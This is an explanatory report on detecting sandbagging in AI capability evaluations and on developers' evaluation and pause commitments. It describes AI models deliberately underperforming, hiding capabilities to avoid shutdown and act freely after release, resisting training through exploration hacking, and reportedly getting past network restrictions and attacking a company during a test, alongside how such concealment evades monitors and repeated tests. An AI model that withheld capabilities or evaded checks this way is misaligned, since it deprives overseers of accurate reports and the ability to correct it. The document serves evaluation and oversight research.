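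*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes interventions on a model's activations that can bring out a withheld capability. These interventions require access to the model's weights, and an evaluator with that access can already use fine-tuning. They would be most useful if they worked on tasks for which nobody has a correct demonstration to train on.

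### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights normally make it perform worse. But if the model is hiding an ability and the concealment is more fragile than the ability, small random changes may disrupt the concealment first and raise the model's score.

Taylor and colleagues measured the effect by dividing a model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where Cedar or Oak sandbagged and 1.04 on tests where they performed normally, and it varied a lot in both groups. Even an honest model should usually have a ratio above 1, because the best of many noisy runs will tend to beat the average by luck. In models that had only been told to sandbag, the ratio was about 2.

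The noise also seems to reveal underperformance of any kind. It helped more the further a model had fallen below the version the red team made it from, and this was much the same with and without the password. An evaluator could still use noise as a first check on short questions, where it takes little compute, but long tasks take much more because each noise level needs several runs.

### Reading concealment from the sequence of scores

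An outside evaluator without access to a model's weights may have only a list of scores. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, ask whether the evaluator can use the scores alone to tell a system that is hiding a dangerous capability from one that lacks it.

In one model, a system performs 50 tasks, and each response gets a danger score between 0 and 90. The evaluator keeps a running total and shuts the system down if the total reaches a limit. A system that stays below the limit is released for a further period, when it can act as it likes. For each task, the system chooses among five ways of behaving, with average danger scores from 2.4 to 78.4. It gains more from dangerous behaviour, but if it is shut down, it loses everything it has gained so far and anything it could have gained after release.

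The system's best strategy is to sandbag. If the limit is generous, it starts with its most dangerous behaviour for roughly five to ten tasks and then becomes more cautious, but a strict limit forces it to be cautious almost from the beginning. The longer it expects to be free afterwards, the more it will give up during the evaluation.

This strategy leaves a pattern in the scores. The evaluator calculates how probable the observed sequence would be if the system were following the best sandbagging strategy, and how probable if it could manage only the least dangerous behaviour. The ratio of the two probabilities is the test statistic, and the evaluator clears the system if incompetence is sufficiently more probable. For any chosen chance of wrongly clearing a sandbagging system, no other test of these two hypotheses clears more of the incompetent ones. (Dyer and colleagues call the chance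 of wrongly clearing a sandbagging system α, because they take sandbagging as their default hypothesis. In inspection terms it is β.)

In simulations with a limit of 500, the test was almost perfect, even when the system expected 10^200 tasks after release. With a limit of 100, it was almost useless once the system expected 100 tasks after release. A system under a generous limit has room to misbehave early on and can be detected from those early scores, whereas one under a strict limit must imitate incompetence throughout.

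The strict limit would also lead the evaluator to shut down many harmless systems. Even the least dangerous behaviour scores above zero in 5% of tasks, and the published probabilities imply that a nearly harmless system would reach a total of 100 in about 55% of evaluations. The evaluator would still be unable to identify the dangerous systems that stayed below the limit.

Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the system unaware of how strict the limit is and how long it might be free after release. This conflicts with inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces the score that raises an alarm. Their test also requires the evaluator to know the system's options and preferences, and they acknowledge that a system could sandbag in a different way if it anticipated the test. The results come only from simulations, so they do not provide an error rate for real evaluations.

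Other patterns may be easier to use. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model might pick certain answer positions too often, as the small Llama model in an earlier section did when told to sandbag. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* suggests that this bias could remain even when the model's accuracy looks plausible. Checking for it would probably not have exposed Cedar, which had learned to reproduce the answer probabilities of a real weaker model.

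### When a model resists the training

Fine-tuning on correct answers requires someone to have them. For open-ended research or unsolved tasks, an evaluator may have to use reinforcement learning instead. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training reinforces the better ones.

Reinforcement learning can draw out a withheld capability only if some attempts succeed. A common version compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average scores. If every attempt fails equally, there is nothing to reinforce. When each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)^16. This is 56% for q = 5% but only 1.6% for q = 0.1%. A model that avoided succeeding during training could therefore keep its ability hidden there as well as on the test. Researchers call this avoidance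 during training exploration hacking.

To test whether a model can withhold a capability, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to do so. One version passed about 65% of coding tests normally but only about 20% when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning recovered the ability when the researchers had trained the withholding in only weakly, but not when they had trained it in thoroughly.

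Supervised fine-tuning recovered the ability in both cases within about 100 training steps. The correct solutions came from a smaller model, so an evaluator may not always need a stronger one. Adding noise to the weights temporarily raised the hidden score. A monitor that saw only the final answers could distinguish the resisting model from weaker honest ones. Jang and colleagues call these results encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had acquired the behaviour through narrow training that is easy to disrupt.

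The experiments also looked for exploration hacking in leading models that had not been trained to do it. Some of these models reasoned about holding back when they had enough information about their training, and did so more often when they found that information in their environment than when the prompt supplied it. They were less successful at acting on this reasoning. The experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning's failure to elicit an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it, though they don't show that current models resist elicitation.

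Supervised training might also fail less visibly. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could perform well on tasks that resemble its training and keep sandbagging on others. Evaluators should therefore measure improvement on new tasks of the kind they care about, not only on tasks that resemble the demonstrations.

### What models trained to sandbag can show

Nearly all this evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a problem. Researchers need them because measuring β requires knowing what a model is hiding. The auditing game is a fairly direct test for a public body that inspects companies, because a dishonest developer could build something very like Cedar.

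A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might be easier to catch. It would probably have to work out when to underperform and by how much, and its written reasoning might reveal this. Cedar didn't need to reason about this because its training had built the behaviour in. A model with its own reasons might also represent its deception more clearly, which would make the deception easier to detect with probes.

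A model that had a reason to hide an ability might be harder to catch if it noticed the elicitation and adapted. A password lock is a fixed habit, and one correct example may break it more easily than it would change such a model. Both of the final game's sandbagging models came from the same original model, and only one blue team examined them, so Taylor and colleagues give no detection rates. Training found every password-locked ability, which is good evidence that it works against that kind of concealment but much weaker evidence that it works against a model that adapts.

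### Why five tests can be worth little more than one

Repeating an unreliable test helps much less when a model withholds a capability consistently. If five inspections each have a 0.6 probability of missing the capability and their misses are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 0.92. If concealment that defeats one inspection always defeats all five, that probability is 0.40, the same as for a single inspection.

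Most real cases probably lie in between. Let c be the probability that the model's concealment defeats every test of a given kind, and let m be the chance of a miss when it does not. Then n tests all miss with probability

c + (1 − c) × m^n.

The table keeps the miss rate of a single test at 0.6 and varies c.

| Shared concealment (c) | 1 test | 3 tests | 5 tests | Any number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
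| **0** | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.92 | up to 1 |
| **0.3** | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.69 | up to 0.70 |
| **0.6** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With c = 0.3, an evaluator cannot find the capability more than 70% of the time, however often the test is repeated. An evaluator who runs three tests finds it 64% of the time. Adding two more tests of the same kind would raise this to 69%, while making the original three fully independent would raise it to 78%.

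Methods with different names are not independent if they rely on the same evidence. Cedar's imitation of a weaker model defeated transcript reading, prompting and the attempt to make it incriminate itself, because all three depended on what the model wrote. Another reader or another fifty prompts would have added little. The methods that exposed Cedar examined its activations or changed its weights.

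Using different kinds of access is not always enough either. The probe, training on other tests and training against refusals all failed on Oak. The two training methods failed because they did not use the tasks on which Oak sandbagged. An evaluator therefore needs to vary the tasks as well as the methods, and to include dangerous tasks in the exact form in which real users would present them. A second evaluation team that designs its own tests may also catch some of what the first team misses, provided that the two teams do not share their questions and assumptions.

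One can measure whether two methods miss models independently by trying both on the same collection of model organisms. Suppose each method misses half of the models. If the misses are independent, both methods should miss the same model about a quarter of the time. If this happens nearly half the time, the second method adds almost nothing. The collection would have to be much larger and more varied than the four sandbagging models in the two auditing games, and the result would apply only to kinds of concealment similar to those in the collection.

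This suggests that the developer with three full evaluations should use a different method in each. One evaluation could use the best available prompts and tools, another could train the model on correct demonstrations, and a third could give a separate team access to the model's internals. The developer can apply all three methods to the last checkpoint.

### Missed capabilities and false alarms

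More tests also create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose each of five independent inspections detects sandbagging with probability 0.4 and wrongly reports it in an honest model with probability 0.1. The evaluator can raise an alarm after one positive result or wait for a second.

| Rule | Sandbagging models found | Honest models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one positive result in five** | 92% | 41% |
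| **At least two positive results in five** | 66% | 8% |

If 5% of models sandbag, only about one alarm in nine is correct under the first rule, and three in ten under the second. However, the second rule loses a quarter of the detections. False alarms can also share a cause. For example, double negatives caused a probe to flag Baobab. When false alarms share a cause, two positive results are weaker confirmation than the table indicates.

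An evaluator can use different standards of evidence to decide what a model can do and whether it deliberately hid a capability. To decide what the model can do, it makes sense to accept the highest score that any sound method produces, since missing a capability is usually more dangerous than overestimating one. Concluding that the model hid the capability deliberately requires stronger evidence, such as a large gain after training together with supporting evidence from the model's internals. Even then, the evaluator should compare the gain with those of honest models on the same test.

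### Reporting a lower bound

A score after elicitation is a lower bound on what the model can do, and an evaluation report should present it as one. Suppose a model attempts 78 hacking exercises and solves 22 without help, 28 with the best prompt, and 50 after training on one correct solution (roughly Oak's results). The evaluator should report the last figure, 64%, and say how the model achieved it.

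Some of those successes may be luck. The usual approximation for a one-sided 95% bound subtracts 1.645 standard errors, which gives

0.64 − 1.645 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 78) ≈ 0.55.

The evaluator can therefore report that the trained model solves at least 55% of exercises like these. The calculation assumes that the evaluator used a separate set of exercises to choose the best trained version, because choosing it on the same exercises would inflate the score.

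The report also needs an allowance for what elicitation may have missed, and how large it should be depends on the method. An evaluator who could only use prompts would have reported 28 of 78, or 36%, which is 28 percentage points too low. That gap is a reasonable first allowance for similar tests without training access, though it comes from only one model. As the AI Security Institute notes, outside testers often lack the access that the better methods require, so their reports will often need a large allowance.

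With training access, the allowance can be smaller. In the auditing game, training on the same test always raised the sandbagging models above their password-unlocked scores. But no number of points can account for a model that resists every method the evaluator tried. The evaluator should report that possibility separately, as a rough probability with reasons, and list the methods that were unavailable.

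If a model solves none of 78 exercises, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate under the test conditions is below about 4%. That limit allows for bad luck but not for sandbagging. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is withholding the capability in a way that no available method can overcome, then sandbagging is a larger source of uncertainty than bad luck.

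## Committing to a schedule and acting on the results

A developer who has planned three different evaluations still has to run them and act on what they find, and the most worrying findings are usually the hardest to act on. Inspector leadership works only if the inspectee believes the announced odds. Careful procedure can make those odds partly credible, but the inspectee's belief also depends on what the inspector would lose by breaking its word.

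### What to publish and what to keep secret

An evaluator can safely publish how many evaluations it will run, the odds that it will test each checkpoint, and the consequences of each kind of result. These deter a developer only if the developer knows them. The dates and test items should stay secret. A developer who knows the items can train a model to fail only on those.

It is harder to decide whether to announce the score that raises an alarm. Announcing it may help deter a developer, but it also lets a system know what score to stay below. One compromise is to publish the level of ability that has consequences, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without help, but keep secret how scores on particular tests are used to judge whether a system has reached that level.

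Secret test dates require trust, because the evaluator could change them. A standard technique from cryptography helps. Suppose a public body always tests checkpoint 10 and draws the other two from the first nine by lottery, which takes 46 tickets with the weights used earlier. Before the run, the body picks a secret number between 1 and 46, say 31, adds a long random string to it, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the result. Without the random string, the company could compute the fingerprints of all 46 numbers and see which one matches. Both sides then take a second number, say 27, from a source that neither controls, such as a public lottery. The winning ticket is the sum of the two numbers, minus 46 if the sum is above 46, so here it is 12.

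The company cannot work out the ticket without the secret number, and the body could not steer the draw because it fixed 31 before it knew 27. After the run, the body reveals the number and the string, and anyone can check that the evaluations took place at the right checkpoints. This proves that the draw was fair, but it does not make anyone act on the results.

### When the company inspects itself

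A promise to run an evaluation is much easier to keep than a promise to act on the results. For example, a developer can pay an outside team in advance, so that skipping the evaluation would save nothing. But acting on a bad result may mean stopping a training run for weeks.

Suppose that stopping costs the company D. The alarm is correct with probability p, and if it is, carrying on would eventually cost the company H. Breaking a public promise to stop would cost it R in reputation, staff or legal trouble. The company stops only if

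D < pH + R.

If stopping costs $100 million, the alarm has a 10% chance of being correct and H is $500 million, then pH is only $50 million. The company's promise to stop is credible if breaking it would cost the company more than the $50 million difference. H includes only the company's own losses, but most of the harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on other people. A company may therefore find it profitable to continue when society would want it to stop.

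R also depends on whether anyone notices. If only the company's own test team sees the result, R may be close to zero, however firmly the company made the promise. D rises when a competitor is close behind.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic rewrote its promise in February 2026 for roughly this last reason. Its earlier policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges there that this situation has not yet arisen.

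In the new version, Anthropic promises to delay in narrower circumstances. It will delay if it has a highly capable model (roughly, one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. It later clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances (Anthropic, 2026, list of updates).

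Critics have focused on how little of the new policy is binding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the safety goals in the accompanying roadmap as "no hard commitments", and thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the plans "fully subject to change".

The old promise applied even when D was at its highest. The new one applies mainly when the company has a clear lead, and D is low then because the company loses less by waiting. This makes the new promise easier to believe, but it no longer covers a close race, which is when outsiders would most want a company to stop. The company also decides for itself whether it has a lead. Rewriting the promise is itself evidence about R, since it shows that the company can withdraw a central promise before keeping it requires a large sacrifice.

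In a smaller case from 2024, Anthropic, which had promised evaluations every three months, finished one set three days late. The company disclosed this, explained that the extra time had improved its elicitation, and extended the interval to six months. The reasoning is sound, since rushed elicitation raises the chance of missing a capability. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a revision is sensible or merely convenient, so they cannot rely much on a schedule that the inspector can revise alone.

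OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if a model reaches the "Critical" level in a field such as cybersecurity, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet that threshold. By then, OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

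After a model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. So companies do sometimes stop at considerable expense. But both pauses followed actual incidents, which made p and H hard to dispute. An alarm about a capability that a model may be withholding would give a company a much weaker reason to stop.

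### What triggers an evaluation

Anthropic's current policy requires a new Risk Report, which includes evaluation results, every three to six months. It also requires an extra analysis when the company publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed. In the second case, the company has 30 days to publish, counted from its finding rather than from the day the model went into use. A 2024 version of the policy used computing power as well as time, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

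OpenAI mostly ties evaluations to stages of development. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how the company meets Californian and European rules, requires evaluations before deployment and says that risk assessment may also take place during development and after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and public release), with a safety review before a model can advance to the next one.

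Other schedules use similar triggers. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves companies to set their own trigger points for lighter evaluations, for instance by time, training compute or stage of development. Under its original 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

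The company can foresee all these triggers, and none is random. This matters little when a company is looking for capabilities that nobody planned, since evenly spaced evaluations suit that task better than random ones. It is a weakness when the law is supposed to check the company, because a developer can prepare for an annual audit or a pre-release review. Release is also a late trigger. Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI found that it might be dangerous enough to require safeguards during development.

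OpenAI now also monitors its models continuously. Classifiers check every token (a word or part of a word) that a monitored model produces in work involving tools, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Checking every period means the inspector doesn't have to choose when to inspect, and it largely removes an agent's opportunity to wait for the inspections to run out. It does not help find a withheld capability, because a model that holds back does nothing that the monitor could detect.

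### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can raise R by making sure somebody notices a broken promise. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that later that month, six AI companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

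Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own policy similarly requires outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to have no conflicts of interest with the company.

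In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access comparable to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), with Apollo's, as reported in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

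| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Office space and internal tools on a par with the company's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| **Information from staff** | Staff may share what they would tell a colleague, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
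| **Control over publication** | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Both evaluators may comment publicly on the redactions. Thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. METR is also an exception at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level of the company's three-tier system, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

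This access removes several obstacles described in earlier sections. Evaluators with access to saved checkpoints can return to any they skipped, and those who can train a model can use the elicitation method that worked best in the auditing game. An evaluator with employee-level access could also place a prepared assignment among a company's real ones, which may be the most practical way to run an unannounced test. The reported terms cover access and publication, but not the timing of tests or the power to stop a run. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but METR lacks a bank regulator's legal powers and can only publish.

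Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, other employees may become more cautious, and evaluators would then learn less from the same formal access.

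### Testing the same developers repeatedly

Evaluators usually test the same companies many times, and every published result reveals something about the tests. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The developer in the model wants high scores, so it resembles a company competing on a public leaderboard more than one hiding a dangerous capability.

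In the model, society cares about many tasks, each with a weight μ for its importance. The evaluator knows only some of them. If it publishes a fixed list, the developer trains for that list and neglects everything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published selection can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator's list omits some important tasks.

Suppose the evaluator instead keeps its list secret and scores the model on one task drawn from it at random. The developer's best response is to maximise its average score over the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by its beliefs π about how likely each one is. If there are ten equally important tasks and the evaluator can test only four, a developer who knows all ten but cannot tell which four will train for all of them. Secrecy therefore leads the developer to use knowledge that the evaluator lacks. This works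 only if the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test, and the advantage disappears if it correctly guesses the four tasks.

The loss to society from a single randomised evaluation is at most

4B × TV(μ, π),

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. If the developer's beliefs match the true importance of the tasks, the distance is zero and so is the loss. The guarantee is weak otherwise. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/4. Suppose the developer gives the evaluator's four tasks a probability of 16% each and the other six 6% each. The distance is then 0.24, and the bound rules out almost nothing.

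A score based on one task is also noisy. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20 points with one task and about 5 with sixteen. But the developer sees the tasks afterwards, and sixteen tasks reveal more about what the evaluator tends to ask. After t rounds with k tasks each, the bound on the loss grows to 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks, the bound stops being informative after about 133 have been revealed, which takes 133 rounds at one task per round but only about eight at sixteen.

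The evaluator can counter this by changing its selection as it discovers gaps, for example from incident reports or audits of its coverage. Old observations then go out of date. If the evaluator replaces a share ρ of its selection in each round, the developer has only about k/ρ useful observations at any time. Truong and colleagues add the variance of the score to the long-run misalignment and derive the number of tasks that minimises the sum:

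k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the task scores. With 400 tasks, a replacement rate of 10% and σ = 0.2, this gives 1.3, so the evaluator should reveal about one task per round and accept a standard error of around 20 points. Few evaluators could use such a score to decide whether a model is safe to release. The formula weighs a unit of variance equally with a unit of misalignment, and an evaluator who needs precision would have to weigh variance more heavily and replace tasks faster.

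The accompanying experiment uses MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. Truong and colleagues estimated eight underlying skills from the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions, and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that required none of four hidden skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among the skills. Under secret random testing, a developer who knew of all eight skills and sampled enough tasks came close to the best result for society. When the evaluator published tasks from its list, the result stayed well below that, however many tasks it published. Over 200 rounds, the misalignment kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its selection, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, the misalignment peaked and then declined. The questions and scores were real, but the developer's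 strategy was simulated, so the experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests how companies behave.

Replacing tasks quickly may be the hardest part in practice. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

The result about leakage probably carries over to concealment. Each revealed task shows a developer that wants a low score on dangerous tasks what to suppress. If the tasks stay secret, the developer has to suppress a wider range of abilities, which is more likely to damage useful ones and leave visible gaps. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also have less need for a public leaderboard, so they can publish a verdict without publishing the tasks.

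### After an alarm

The evaluator should decide before the run how to respond to an alarm, since either acting on it or dismissing it could be a mistake. In the earlier example, where at least one of five tests was positive, only about one alarm in nine was correct. Suppose the evaluator follows up with a second method that relies on different evidence, detects 70% of sandbagging and has a 10% false alarm rate. A positive result multiplies the odds of sandbagging by seven, raising the probability from about 11% to about 45%. A negative result lowers it from about 11% to about 4%, slightly below the 5% assumed before any testing.

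The second method takes time, and the evaluator must decide what the model may do in the meantime. A temporary restriction is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is correct, multiplied by the harm the restriction would prevent, exceeds the loss the restriction would cause. After the first alarm, the preventable harm has to be about nine times the loss. This condition is easy to meet for a week without internet access or a short delay to wider internal use, but hard to meet for abandoning a training run. After a positive second result, the harm needs to be only a little over twice the loss.

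The restriction should preserve the evidence. A developer who retrains the model immediately may remove the signs of sandbagging without removing the capability, and loses the chance to find out what happened. The developer should save the checkpoint, the logs and the original test results before retraining. In the running example, an alarm at checkpoint 4 should change the plan for the other two evaluations. The second could test the same checkpoint with a different method, leaving the third for checkpoint 10.

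Under OpenAI's rule for its monitoring system, staff are expected to pause an activity when the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is easier to keep than a promise to pause after deliberation, because nobody has to win an argument for stopping while the harm from delay grows. A new control can stop further model output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家.

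The same default would be too crude for sandbagging, which nobody could rule out in half an hour. It would also be burdensome if most alarms were false, and staff who see many false alarms may start to dismiss them too quickly. A tiered response seems better, with a light automatic restriction first and more burdensome measures only after confirmation. The evaluator should also publish how often its alarms are false, so outsiders can judge whether it has good reasons for dismissing them.

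### Penalties that reward hiding

Every consequence of a high score gives somebody a reason to lower the score. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and development of a model at the "Critical" level must stop if adequate safeguards have not been specified. The incentive to conceal a capability therefore jumps at exactly the level where concealment would be most dangerous.

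The earlier inequality can help an evaluator decide where to intervene. The inspectee loses s by showing a capability and h if caught hiding it, and the evaluation misses a hidden capability with probability β. If β is 0.6, hiding is the better choice unless h is more than 2.5 times s. Better elicitation that halves β to 0.3 lowers the multiple to about 1.4. Replacing a ban with safeguards that halve s also halves the h needed to deter hiding.

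Another remedy is to make low scores less valuable. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, and it counts a single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound. Its 2025 framework responds to sandbagging with better elicitation or a conservative upper estimate. Suppose the evaluator distrusts a low score with probability u and then imposes the same cost s as for a high one. Hiding now pays only if

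(1 − β)h + βus < s.

With β = 0.6 and u = 0.5, the penalty for hiding has to be only 1.75 times s instead of 2.5. However, a model that lacks the capability also has its low score distrusted half the time. An evaluator can make this less frequent by distrusting low scores only when the model recognised the test or the elicitation was weak. A developer can then earn a trusted low score by giving evaluators more access.

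OpenAI's proposals from September 2026 move in this direction. They recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and blocking a run if recognition reaches a set level, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But a developer under pressure to get below that level might train its models to stop mentioning tests, which is much easier than making the tests realistic. To prevent this, the measure would have to include evidence from the model's internals, and the developer would have to keep that evidence out of training.

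These remedies are easier to apply to a company than to a model. A law can fine a company for concealment or protect it when it discloses a dangerous result early. A developer could promise a model that honest performance will lead to external safeguards instead of retraining, but the promise affects only a model that believes it and cares about the difference. Kimi K2.6 often doubted the note about what its scores would mean, and a model could doubt a promise for the same reasons. The developer would also have to keep the promise after finding a capability it badly wanted to remove.
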